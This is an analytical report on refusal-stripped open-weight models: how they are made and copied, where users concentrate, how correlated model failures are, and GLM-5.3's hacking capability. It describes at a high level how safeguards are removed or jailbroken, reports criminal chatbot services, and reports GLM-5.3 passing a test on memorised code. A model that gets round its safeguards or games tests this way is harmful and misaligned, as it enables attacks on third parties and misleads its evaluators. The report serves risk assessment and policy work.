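One example is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by huihui-ai, a prolific publisher of stripped models, which had about 216,000 downloads when an informal test compared it with the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the stripped version scored 83.8 percent and the original 84.4 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each have a popular but wrong answer. The score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent on questions with one correct option, and by about 7 points when several options could be correct. The stripped version is therefore more likely to repeat common misconceptions, and its users will tend to get the same ones. huihui-ai itself calls its method crude,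 so a more careful edit might do less damage.

Tests of other models differ on how much performance a model loses when its refusals are removed. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models before and after their refusals were removed. No score changed by more than 2.1 points, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 65.7 to 66.2 percent, which is within the margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports larger losses for four models on three harder reasoning tests. With two exceptions, the models did worse without their refusals, typically by 5 to 30 percent of their original score.

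MMLU depends heavily on recall, while the harder tests need more steps of reasoning. Stripping may therefore harm a model's knowledge less than its reasoning. This is only a guess, because the two papers used different models. If it is right, users of a stripped model would still have access to most of the original's knowledge but would tend to fail on the same multi-step problems.

Stripping can also change a model's judgement on subjects unrelated to refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether two stripped huihui-ai models and their originals could predict if shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The originals never refused this task. Given the same information, the stripped versions predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7.4 points for a Qwen model. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting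 the market. The paper is a draft by a single independent researcher, but its design is careful. Finding the same bias in two model families suggests that even users of different stripped models may share some errors.

Fafuła also asked for each prediction five times, with the models' usual randomness switched on. All five answers agreed in 91 to 95 percent of cases, for both the stripped models and the originals. Two people who ask one model the same yes-or-no question will therefore usually get the same answer, whether or not it is right, though longer answers can vary more.

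Some shared faults come from the files distributed with a model rather than from its weights. The stripped Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions it received. Fafuła noticed, discarded the results and ran the test again with the correct file. Someone who downloaded the model and used the included file could have had the same problem without knowing.

Damage that all users share makes the model less likely to be adequate for any of them. If stripping lowered that chance from 10 to 8 percent in the example of the thousand people, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success would also fall to 8 percent. But stripping could still raise the expected number of successes, because the model would now answer everyone it would have refused before.

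### Compliance without competence

The stripped Llama answered a question about a vehicle attack with a list of 18 points. The benchmark records that the model provided what the user asked for, but not whether a person could act on it. The pilot did compare answers with what a web search easily finds, and about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond that. This comparison is closer to a measure of uplift, but it is still a judgement about text, and a complete answer about a biological toxin, for example, can be wrong.

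Models that comply equally often can differ in ability. In Sokhansanj's tests, some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all refusals from coding models of three sizes. The smallest then completed the test task 25 to 48 percent of the time, while the largest completed it 88 to 97 percent of the time.

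Two stripped models can therefore have the same compliance rate but very different capability limits. Llama's score of 3 doesn't show which tasks are too hard for it.

There is also little evidence about how the models are used. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no sign of terrorists or extremist groups using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. Its maker, a self-identified Nazi, had removed a model's safeguards and sold the result for $14.88.

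The organization separately tracks more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. One is the November 2025 car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that a member of the group behind the plot had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. ChatGPT is a closed service with safeguards, so at least some plotters seek help from AI without using a stripped model.

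## Dolphin and huihui-ai: a few models behind thousands of copies and applications

Most of the models on Hugging Face that have had their refusals removed are repackaged copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, about 1,800 of which derive from originals by a single account, huihui-ai. People who pick different copies of the same model share its errors and capability limit, so their misuse attempts are less independent than if they had used separate models.

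### Who makes the copies

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and also listed everything that 15 prolific makers had published there. This produced 17,727 repositories, the pages where users store a model's files, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the repositories and discarded 30 percent as irrelevant. Besides the originals and copies, it identified 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets.

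Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many models with safeguards removed its search missed. The method may also make production look more concentrated than it is, because it covered all the models from 15 prolific makers but only those that matched a search term from everyone else.

At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61 percent of them made only one. At least 1,011 accounts made copies, but copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, while 22 accounts made 31 percent of the originals. The largest copier, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies and takes requests on a public page with about 3,000 discussions. Triangle104 made 936 and RichardErkhov made 364. RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may be only two operations.

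huihui-ai made 192 originals, under 6 percent of the total, but they are the source of 22 percent of the copies. That is about nine copies per original, compared with two per original for everybody else.

### More access but no new ability

Repackaging lets more people run a model, and each copy keeps the model available if the original disappears. But the repackager adds no training, so the copy has no knowledge that the original lacks. Compression tends to reduce a model's ability slightly and doesn't restore refusals. Lin and colleagues found that compressed models complied with 68 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72 percent for the same models before compression.

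Copies therefore increase the number of attempts without increasing the number of sources. In the example of a model with a 10 percent chance of being adequate, a hundred users have a 6.3 percent chance of at least one success. If nine repackaged copies bring in another 900 users, the expected number of successes rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, but the chance of at least one success rises only to 10 percent. Counting the original and its copies as ten separate models would wrongly put that chance at 48 percent.

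Because some copies are more compressed than others, their users' outcomes are slightly less alike, but mostly because the worse copies add failures.

10a Labs argues that the growth of applications depends more on how easy models are to use than on how many exist. Developers published about 30 applications a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, around the time Ollama's registry matured and months before the stripping tool Heretic multiplied the production of stripped models. In their documentation, 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention a direct download from Hugging Face. The timing fits the argument but does not prove it, since the models also improved in 2025. However, the earlier growth in applications did not depend on the many new models made with Heretic.

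### What the removal of Triangle104 achieved

After 10a Labs collected its data, Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say who removed them or why. The account had made 11 percent of all the copies, so the removal probably inconvenienced some users. Anyone whose software downloaded a model from its pages had to find another copy, and some casual users may have given up.

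Triangle104 had repackaged other people's models, however, so the originals stayed up after its removal. Other repackagers had copied many of the same models, and people who had already downloaded a file still had it. 10a Labs concludes that the models persist, but it does not report how many of the 936 had another compressed copy on the site. Some may not have had one, which would make them harder to run on a laptop now.

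Removing an original model is no more effective once other accounts have copied it. 10a Labs therefore calls the repackagers the narrowest point in the supply chain, because action against a few accounts would affect about half of the copies. This is true of the copies online on any given day, but repackaging is largely automated, and Hugging Face hosts a tool that does it, so new accounts could replace many of the lost copies.

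In 2025 Lin and colleagues also found copies of a third of the models in their collection on other platforms, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. According to WXXI News, Heretic's developer is working to keep his tool available in case platforms take down models stripped of their safeguards.

Takedowns can still reduce harms that happen often. If they cut the number of attempts in the example from 1,000 to 500, the expected number of successes would also halve. But the chance of at least one success would fall only from 10 to 9.9 percent, so takedowns on this scale would do almost nothing to prevent a rare catastrophe that depends on one adequate model.

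### Why published counts range from 6,000 to over 29,000

Journalists and researchers have published very different counts of stripped models on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives one of the lower counts, and also reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

| Reported by | Date of count | What the count includes | Number |
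|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | over 6,500 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models judged to lack safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
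| CBS News, from Tech Against Terrorism | September 2026 | Repositories that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 |

The lowest figure covers only one method of removing safeguards, and both lower figures depend on labels that a model's maker may not have used. The larger figures come from wider searches, and compressed copies also inflate them, making up about 75 percent of Lin and colleagues' collection and 66 percent of 10a Labs' total.

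Growth explains part of the range. WXXI News reports that Hugging Face had about 600 abliterated models in 2024. 10a Labs counted a peak of about 1,080 uploads a month in early 2026, and at that rate its total would have reached about 20,000 by late September. The remaining gap between 20,000 and 29,000 must come from faster growth, a broader search, or repositories that GPT-5 would have discarded as irrelevant.

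The 2025 collection counts base models that never had safeguards as "uncensored", and they make up at least five of its ten most downloaded models. They include Mistral-7B-v0.1, with 20 million downloads, and GPT-J, with 5.9 million. The top ten account for nearly half of all downloads in the collection, so an average across it is a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards were removed.

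Download counts are also a poor guide to use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that outdated software keeps loading models from before 2023 automatically, without anyone making meaningful use of them. To correct for this, the paper counts only downloads in the first year after a model's release. It also distinguishes between crediting a download to the modified model and to the base model behind it. Crediting the base model, or at least crediting copies to their originals, is the better way to count how many sources misusers depend on.

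The figure of 29,000 is a reasonable measure of how easy it is to find a model stripped of its safeguards. 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals is a better starting point for estimating the number of independent sources of ability, but it is still far too high because the makers of those models often started from the same base models.

### 1,643 applications and about ten sources

Applications are closer to actual use than copies, which only show that a model is available. Among 44,705 candidates on GitHub, 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to a model stripped of its safeguards. Of these, 499 run on developer Eric Hartford's Dolphin family and 109 on models by huihui-ai. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to its place in Ollama's registry.

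The effective number of sources, introduced earlier, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The study does not give a full breakdown of the other 1,035 applications by model. Suppose, to allow for as much variety as possible, that each of them uses a model that no other application uses. The sum of the squared shares is then

(499/1,643)² + (109/1,643)² + 1,035 × (1/1,643)² ≈ 0.097

and the effective number of sources is 1/0.097, or about 10.3. A plain count would give 1,037 sources. The effective number is so much lower almost entirely because of Dolphin: if one source has 30 percent of the applications, the number cannot exceed 10.8, however varied the rest are.

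The true figure is probably below ten, since some of the other applications must share models. If no family is larger than Dolphin, the lowest possible figure is about 3.6, and it would be that low only if two other families were as large as Dolphin.

Suppose a thousand misuse attempts were spread across models in the same proportions as the applications. With the same invented probabilities as before, and if each model's adequacy is independent of the others', the chance of at least one success would be 54 percent with the greatest possible variety of models and 31 percent with the least. It would be 10 percent if every attempt used the same model and 63 percent if all the attempts were independent. So a concentration like Dolphin's reduces the chance of any success, but much less than a single shared model would, because each less popular model adds its own chance of success.

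Counting every application equally may give the wrong weights. GitHub users can mark projects they like with a star, and the 109 applications that run on huihui-ai models have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars, or 37 percent. If stars were a good measure of use, the effective number of sources could be no higher than about seven. Stars measure attention more than use, but weighting by them also gives a small effective number of sources.

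### How reliable the estimate is

The calculation treats each family as one source, but a family contains several models. 10a Labs and Lin and colleagues mention at least five Dolphin models, four built on Mistral models and one on Meta's Llama 3. If the 499 applications were spread evenly over five models, the upper limit would rise from about 10 to 43. That higher limit is right only if the five models succeed and fail independently, which is unlikely because they have the same maker and most are built on the same company's models.

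The search method, on the other hand, could make Dolphin's share look larger than it is. 10a Labs found many of the applications by searching for the names of known models, so it would tend to miss applications that use obscure ones.

Some applications on GitHub have no fixed model, and users choose any "uncensored" model from Ollama when they install the program. Lin and colleagues identified 52 commercial websites that advertise uncensored AI services and offer at least one open-weight model without safeguards. The most common is MythoMax, a model used for role-play and storytelling, which 18 of the sites (35 percent) offer. Its share of the sites' requests may not be 35 percent, because 79 percent of the 52 sites offer more than one model.

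Customers of different services may not know they are using the same model. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, offers two Dolphin models under its own names, "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues identified them from users' discussions. A user who checks Muah.AI's answers on another site could be asking the same model again.

The most serious limitation is that applications are not misuse attempts. An application may have thousands of users or none, and the average one on GitHub has about seven stars. The study doesn't show which models the explicitly malicious applications use, though it describes one developer who published two hacking tools that both run on the same Dolphin model. If misusers were much more or less concentrated on a few models than ordinary users, the figure of ten would not apply to them.

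### WormGPT and the services before Dolphin

Criminals were buying AI services before most of these applications existed. The best known was WormGPT. According to IT Brew's *Cybercriminals are using AI tools to make phishing easier* (2023), it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Nobody had to remove safeguards from GPT-J, because EleutherAI had never trained it to refuse requests.

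WormGPT's use of GPT-J is less certain than later accounts suggest. Lin, Liao and colleagues (*Malla*, 2024) paid for access but never received it, and other buyers complained of the same thing. They traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between July and September 2023. Some of those customers may have paid without ever getting to use a criminal chatbot, which is another reason not to count sales as misuse attempts.

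Of the 212 malicious services in the study, 14 were products for sale on underground markets and 198 were chatbots that people had published on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites for sharing AI applications. Lin and colleagues identified eight underlying models, of which two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ran 174 of the 198 chatbots, so their effective number of sources was about 1.3. Heavy dependence on one model is therefore not limited to users of stripped models, and in 2023 it was greater among people who jailbroke a popular closed model.

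Those people used the same model but not always the same jailbreak, and their results differed widely. Three of the services for sale appeared to run on GPT-3.5. When asked for malicious code, they returned code that compiled 67, 22 and 5 percent of the time. Two others, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, appeared to use OpenAI's older Davinci-003, which Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. The code from these two compiled 57 and 65 percent of the time. This smaller gap is what one would expect if refusals add variation. But five services are weak evidence, and the sellers' own instructions to the models may explain some of the difference.

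Lin and colleagues gave nine of the services a harder task: writing programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. The services ran on several different models, so counting models would have overstated the number of independent chances of success. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, but a task can still be too hard for every model attackers have.

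Services that use a closed model also depend on the company that runs it. When OpenAI retired its Davinci models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working. FreedomGPT, which ran on the open-weight Luna model, was still operating in March. Its operator could shut it down, but no single company could disable every service that used Luna, because they could run on separate copies.

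### If most applications are harmless

Many people who build on models stripped of safeguards have no criminal purpose. Of the 1,643 applications, 10a Labs classed 411, or a quarter, as explicitly malicious and considered the rest ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots are the largest group, at 37 percent, and another 16 percent process documents. 10a Labs stresses that the developers deliberately chose a model without safeguards, but that choice is weak evidence of bad intent, since someone summarizing police reports or medical files may simply want a model that doesn't refuse.

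In an earlier count for Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects and classed only 14 of 229 applications, or 6 percent, as malicious. They judged most of the rest to have benign purposes. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,643 applications would be malicious instead of 411. But the two counts define "malicious" differently. All 14 applications were for explicit or offensive role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Some of this is legal, while 10a Labs' category includes hacking, fraud and malware. The 6 percent figure is more trustworthy for its own sample because people reviewed the applications, but it is weak evidence of how many hacking tools exist.

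The best evidence on actual harm is thin. Lin and colleagues compared malicious content they generated with the 2023 services to real malware reports, 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and found no match. That comparison would miss most real use, because a model seldom produces the same text twice and the sample of emails was tiny. Still, the lack of a match means that the existence of a service cannot substitute for evidence of attacks.

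So there may be far fewer misuse attempts than we would expect from the number of applications. There could also be more, since criminals can use ordinary chatbot applications, not just ones designed for crime. Neither possibility makes the attempts more independent. Harmless demand may even make them less independent, because repackagers like mradermacher respond to requests from all kinds of users, and the models that hobbyists ask for become the easiest for criminals to find.

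## Heretic: whether thousands of different stripped models are independent

Heretic, a free tool that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025, automates the removal of refusals from open-weight models. In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 original stripped models a month on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs. In the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

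People who want to misuse AI can now choose among thousands of stripped models by different makers. If those models succeeded and failed independently, a thousand people spread across them would come much closer to making a thousand independent attempts. But nearly four in five stripped models and copies come from four families of base models, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

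### More models and more makers

10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5 percent of that month's originals. In early 2026 Heretic's share was 54 percent. The other 46 percent would come to about 155 models a month, above the old rate of 89, so Heretic may not explain all of the growth. However, the labels on 21 percent of originals don't show how their makers removed the refusals, and some of those models may also have been made with Heretic.

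Heretic users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49 percent published only one, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used retraining. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 base-model families in 79 days.

Weidmann told the Financial Times, in an article The Irish Times republished in May 2026, that people had used Heretic to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. 10a Labs' rates imply only about 1,500 new originals, by all methods, between Heretic's release and early March, so Weidmann's figure probably includes later models, repackaged copies, or both. The downloads average about 3,700 per model, including repeat downloads.

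### The same file, the same base model or different base models

People who use the same stripped model, or repackaged copies of it, share its knowledge, its capability limit and any damage from stripping.

If two people use versions of the same base model stripped by different makers, they still share its knowledge and capability limit, but stripping may have damaged one version more than the other. People using versions of different base models don't necessarily share the same knowledge, limit or damage, although the developers may have trained those base models on much the same text.

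Suppose a base model has a 12.5 percent chance of being adequate for the hardest step of a task, and an adequate model has an 80 percent chance of staying adequate after stripping. Each stripped version then has a 10 percent chance of being adequate, as in the earlier examples. If a thousand people all use one version, the chance of at least one success is 10 percent. If they split evenly among ten versions, each stripped separately, the chance rises to 12.5 percent. If the base model is adequate, at least one of the ten versions almost certainly stays adequate, but stripping cannot make an inadequate base model adequate. With ten unrelated base models, the chance in the earlier examples was 48 percent.

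Exam scores suggest that stripping damages some models more than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of 349 open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, about two dozen of which have names that mark them as stripped. Five stripped versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from three accounts, scored between 41 and 44 percent, and the original scored 43. But a stripped version of Llama 3 70B scored 45 percent, compared with 52 for the original. People who happened to choose that version could have avoided the loss by choosing a better one.

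Heretic may make this kind of damage more uniform. If about half of new stripped models come from one tool, a flaw in that tool could appear in all of those models, whoever ran it. In the example, if all ten versions had the same damage, the chance of at least one success would fall back to 10 percent, the same as for a single version.

### Four families of base models

10a Labs traced 57 percent of the stripped models and copies to base models by Western developers and 38 percent to Chinese ones. Meta's Llama accounts for 52 percent of the Western group, Google's Gemma for 17 percent and Mistral's models for 15 percent. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80 percent of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30 percent of the total, Gemma for about 10 percent and Mistral for about 9 percent.

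Even if every remaining model belongs to its own family, these shares give an effective number of only about five families, compared with 3,471 originals.

But it is too low as a count of base models, because a family contains many models of different sizes and ages. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open-weight models. A large recent Qwen model can do things that a small old one can't. Still, 41 percent of the stripped models and copies have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary laptops, so many of them probably have similarly low limits on what they can do.

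The mix of families also changes as base models gain and lose popularity. Lambert and Brand tracked new modified versions of about 1,500 leading open models, stripped or not. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. If stripped models had the February mix, the effective number of families would be about two. They seem to be less concentrated, because 10a Labs found that all Chinese base models together, including Qwen, have supplied between 43 and 51 percent of new stripped models and related uploads since mid-2025. 10a Labs thinks makers choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used. If so, thousands of makers who never consult each other will still tend to switch to the same new base model at about the same time.

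Both counts depend on labels. Lambert and Brand used a tag on Hugging Face that names a model's parent, and 10a Labs could not establish the origin of 6.3 percent of its entries, mostly copies of models with invented names. Comparing models' mistakes can reveal links that labels miss. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The figure was 97 percent for two Llama models, one of which extends the other. Such close agreement is good reason to suspect a common origin, but it isn't proof. The same comparison could show whether two stripped models with unrelated names have the same base.

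### How often AI models fail together

Researchers have measured how often models fail together on exam questions, on workplace-style tasks and when grading other models' answers. None of the available measurements cover misuse attempts, so these results can only suggest how a shared model might affect people who try to cause harm.

The strongest correlation comes from agents that run on the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules decided whether each agent had met its requirements. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed in 90 percent of the cases where at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92.

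That figure may be too high for two strangers who use the same model separately, since the second agent in the experiment received the first one's work and could inherit its mistakes. But giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, even though the handover stayed the same. This is good evidence that sharing a model matters in itself. Using models from two different companies, rather than two different models from the same company, made no significant further difference, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that it would.

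*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the closest evidence on versions of one base model. It tested "judges", language models that decide which of two answers is better. Two of the judges were trained from the same Qwen model with the same method, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

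This is surprisingly low for two nearly identical models. In the example of ten versions of one base model, the correlation between two versions' adequacy is 0.78. The low figure may be because judges often face close calls, where a tiny change in the weights can tip the decision. By contrast, retraining with different random numbers won't supply a missing fact. Stripped versions of one base model are therefore probably more correlated on tasks that depend on rare knowledge than on tasks that depend on judgement, but nobody seems to have measured this.

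Models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model.

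Kohli's figure may overstate how much the models have in common, because he deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. If nine models prefer a reasonable minority reading, they count as nine models that made the same error. But he got similar results, between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes, on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Models therefore seem to have common weaknesses that people don't share.

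Hossain and colleagues found a lower correlation between smaller models. They used five open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, and prompted each in two ways to get ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges from the same model family were clearly more correlated than judges from different families on one set of questions, but slightly less correlated on another.

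Better models seem to be more alike. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, and 0.20 among the open-weight models on the same questions. Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency in 71 models on another leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. This rate was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

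Kim and colleagues' measure is less suited to studying misuse than the other two, because a person who gets a wrong answer fails whether or not someone else got the same one. But the trend they found is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' comparison. If open-weight models follow that trend as they improve, switching from one company's model to another's will add less independence than it does now.

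### What the measurements imply for a thousand attempts

Suppose that a thousand people split evenly among ten stripped models from different base models, each with a 10 percent chance of being adequate. Treat the hardest step of the task as if it were one of the test questions, so that the correlation between errors is also the correlation between the models' adequacy. One simple assumption is that, with probability s, the ten models are all adequate or all inadequate together, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two is then s, and

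P(at least one success) = s × 10% + (1 − s) × 48%

With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, this gives 33 percent. If the correlation instead comes from a shared factor that raises or lowers every model's chance by degrees (statisticians would use a beta distribution), the result is 26 percent. The table shows both results as a range.

| How the thousand attempts are spread | Chance of at least one success | Effective number of attempts |
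|---|---|---|
| One stripped model | 10% | 105 |
| Ten separately stripped versions of one base model | 12.5% | 133 |
| Ten base models, correlation 0.39 | 26–33% | about 300–400 |
| Ten base models, correlation 0.21 | 34–40% | about 410–510 |
| Ten unrelated base models | 48% | 655 |

The expected number of successes is one in every row. Misuse attempts are less independent when they all rely on a single file. Using different base models restores part of that independence, but using different makers' versions of the same base model restores very little. Heretic has mostly added different makers' versions, because it can only modify existing base models.

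The row for ten versions of one base model is the least certain. If their correlation were as low as the 0.36 to 0.39 between Hossain and colleagues' twin judges, the chance would be about the same as for ten different base models. The 12.5 percent figure assumes that stripping can damage a model but can't give it new abilities. That is reasonable for methods that only remove refusals, but some makers also retrain their models or merge them with others, and a few of those models may have abilities that the base model lacks.

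### What if everyone could strip a model themselves?

If anyone can strip a model in minutes with a free tool, it may seem wrong to treat the published stripped version as a common cause. Without that version, the same people could strip the base model themselves, which would make the base model the real common cause.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so there is now almost no safe period between a base model's release and its first stripped version. The capabilities of stripped models therefore depend mostly on what developers choose to release. A person close to Meta told the newspaper that the company withholds models it thinks pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

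Whether the published version still matters depends on how many people would remove the safeguards themselves. Suppose that, without it, all thousand misusers would strip the same base model. If that model is adequate, each of them has the 80 percent chance of keeping it adequate.

| People who strip the model themselves | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.5% |
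| 500 | 0.5 | 12.3% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.1% |

With the published version, the expected number of successes is one and the chance of at least one is 10 percent. For a rare catastrophe, the objection holds if at least 200 of the thousand people would strip the model themselves, because the chance of a success would then be no lower without the published version. It could be slightly higher, since people would no longer all depend on one person's stripping. For fraud and other frequent harms, the objection holds only if nearly everyone would strip the model themselves, because expected successes are proportional to the number of people who try.

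Nobody knows how many would. About a thousand accounts have published a stripped model, and Weidmann claims 13 million downloads for those made with Heretic alone. This suggests most people prefer a finished model, even allowing for repeated downloads. But someone who strips a model at home and keeps it leaves no public trace. The people who would give up are also likely to be the less skilled ones, whose attempts were least likely to succeed, so losing them would reduce the danger by less than the table suggests.

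Publishing a stripped model most obviously adds convenience, because users don't have to strip it themselves. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that stripping a model used to take a more informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for the average person.

A cautious user of a published version can also look up its test scores or read what others say about it. Someone who strips a model at home may damage it as badly as the maker of that Llama 3 70B version did, and never notice. The published tests mostly measure exam knowledge and willingness to answer, so they don't show whether a model can help with a particular crime. But they do help people avoid the worst versions, which raises the average quality of the models in use. They also lead people to choose the same few versions, which makes misuse attempts less independent.

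Finally, a published version can become the default, as Dolphin did through Ollama. People who use an application built on it don't have to choose a base model. Removing such a default would not necessarily spread users more widely across base models. If they each stripped their own model, many would probably start from whichever base model was most popular at the time. By Lambert and Brand's figures, most of them would now start from a Qwen model.

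## GLM-5.3: one near-frontier release adapted for hacking

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. By early October, people were sharing versions with the safeguards removed, some advertised for attacks.

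Most of the stripped models discussed so far are small or old. A strong new one is more likely to be capable enough for a hard task, and everyone gets access to its abilities within the same few weeks.

### The release and Anthropic's test

Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for extra safety testing. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

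*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because both started from the same pre-trained model. Hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, and scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Two models with the same pre-training can therefore have very different capability limits. Removing a model's refusals doesn't raise its limit, but a developer with enough computing power can raise it through further post-training.

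*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. One test asked for working exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). This small difference may be due to chance.

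The 12 percent figure doesn't show how much a second or tenth attacker adds to the chance of a working exploit. The test covers 41 flaws, so 410 attempts presumably means ten tries at each. If every flaw is equally hard and the tries are independent, ten people who each try the same flaw once have a 73 percent chance of at least one working exploit. But the model would also score 12 percent if it always succeeded on five flaws and never on the other 36, and then ten people would do no better than one.

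Some of the model's successes may also depend on memorized code. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Every user has this advantage when attacking well-known open-source programs, but not when attacking private software.

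### How much stripping adds

Anthropic also made a version with the safeguards stripped out, which complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Two simple ways around the original model's safeguards had worked 64 and 92 percent of the time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that these figures come from different test conditions. On three standard refusal tests, the stripped version still refused about 2, 3 and 12 percent of requests. Its scientific ability was unchanged, and its scores on some hacking tests fell by only a few percent.

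For many attackers, the original model would work almost as well as one with its safeguards removed. Irregular gave the unmodified GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Even at the 64 percent answer rate, removing the safeguards would multiply expected successes by only about 1.6, compared with about six in the earlier example, where the original answered 17 percent of requests.

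Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 is also harder than stripping them from a small model. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of chip time, at a cost of about $4,400, whereas reporters stripped Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. A cheaper method may exist, but fewer people will strip a model this large themselves, so publishing a stripped version makes more difference than it would for a small model.

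Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that GLM-5.3 without its safeguards needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. Many people who download it will therefore never attempt to misuse it, unless they rent the hardware.

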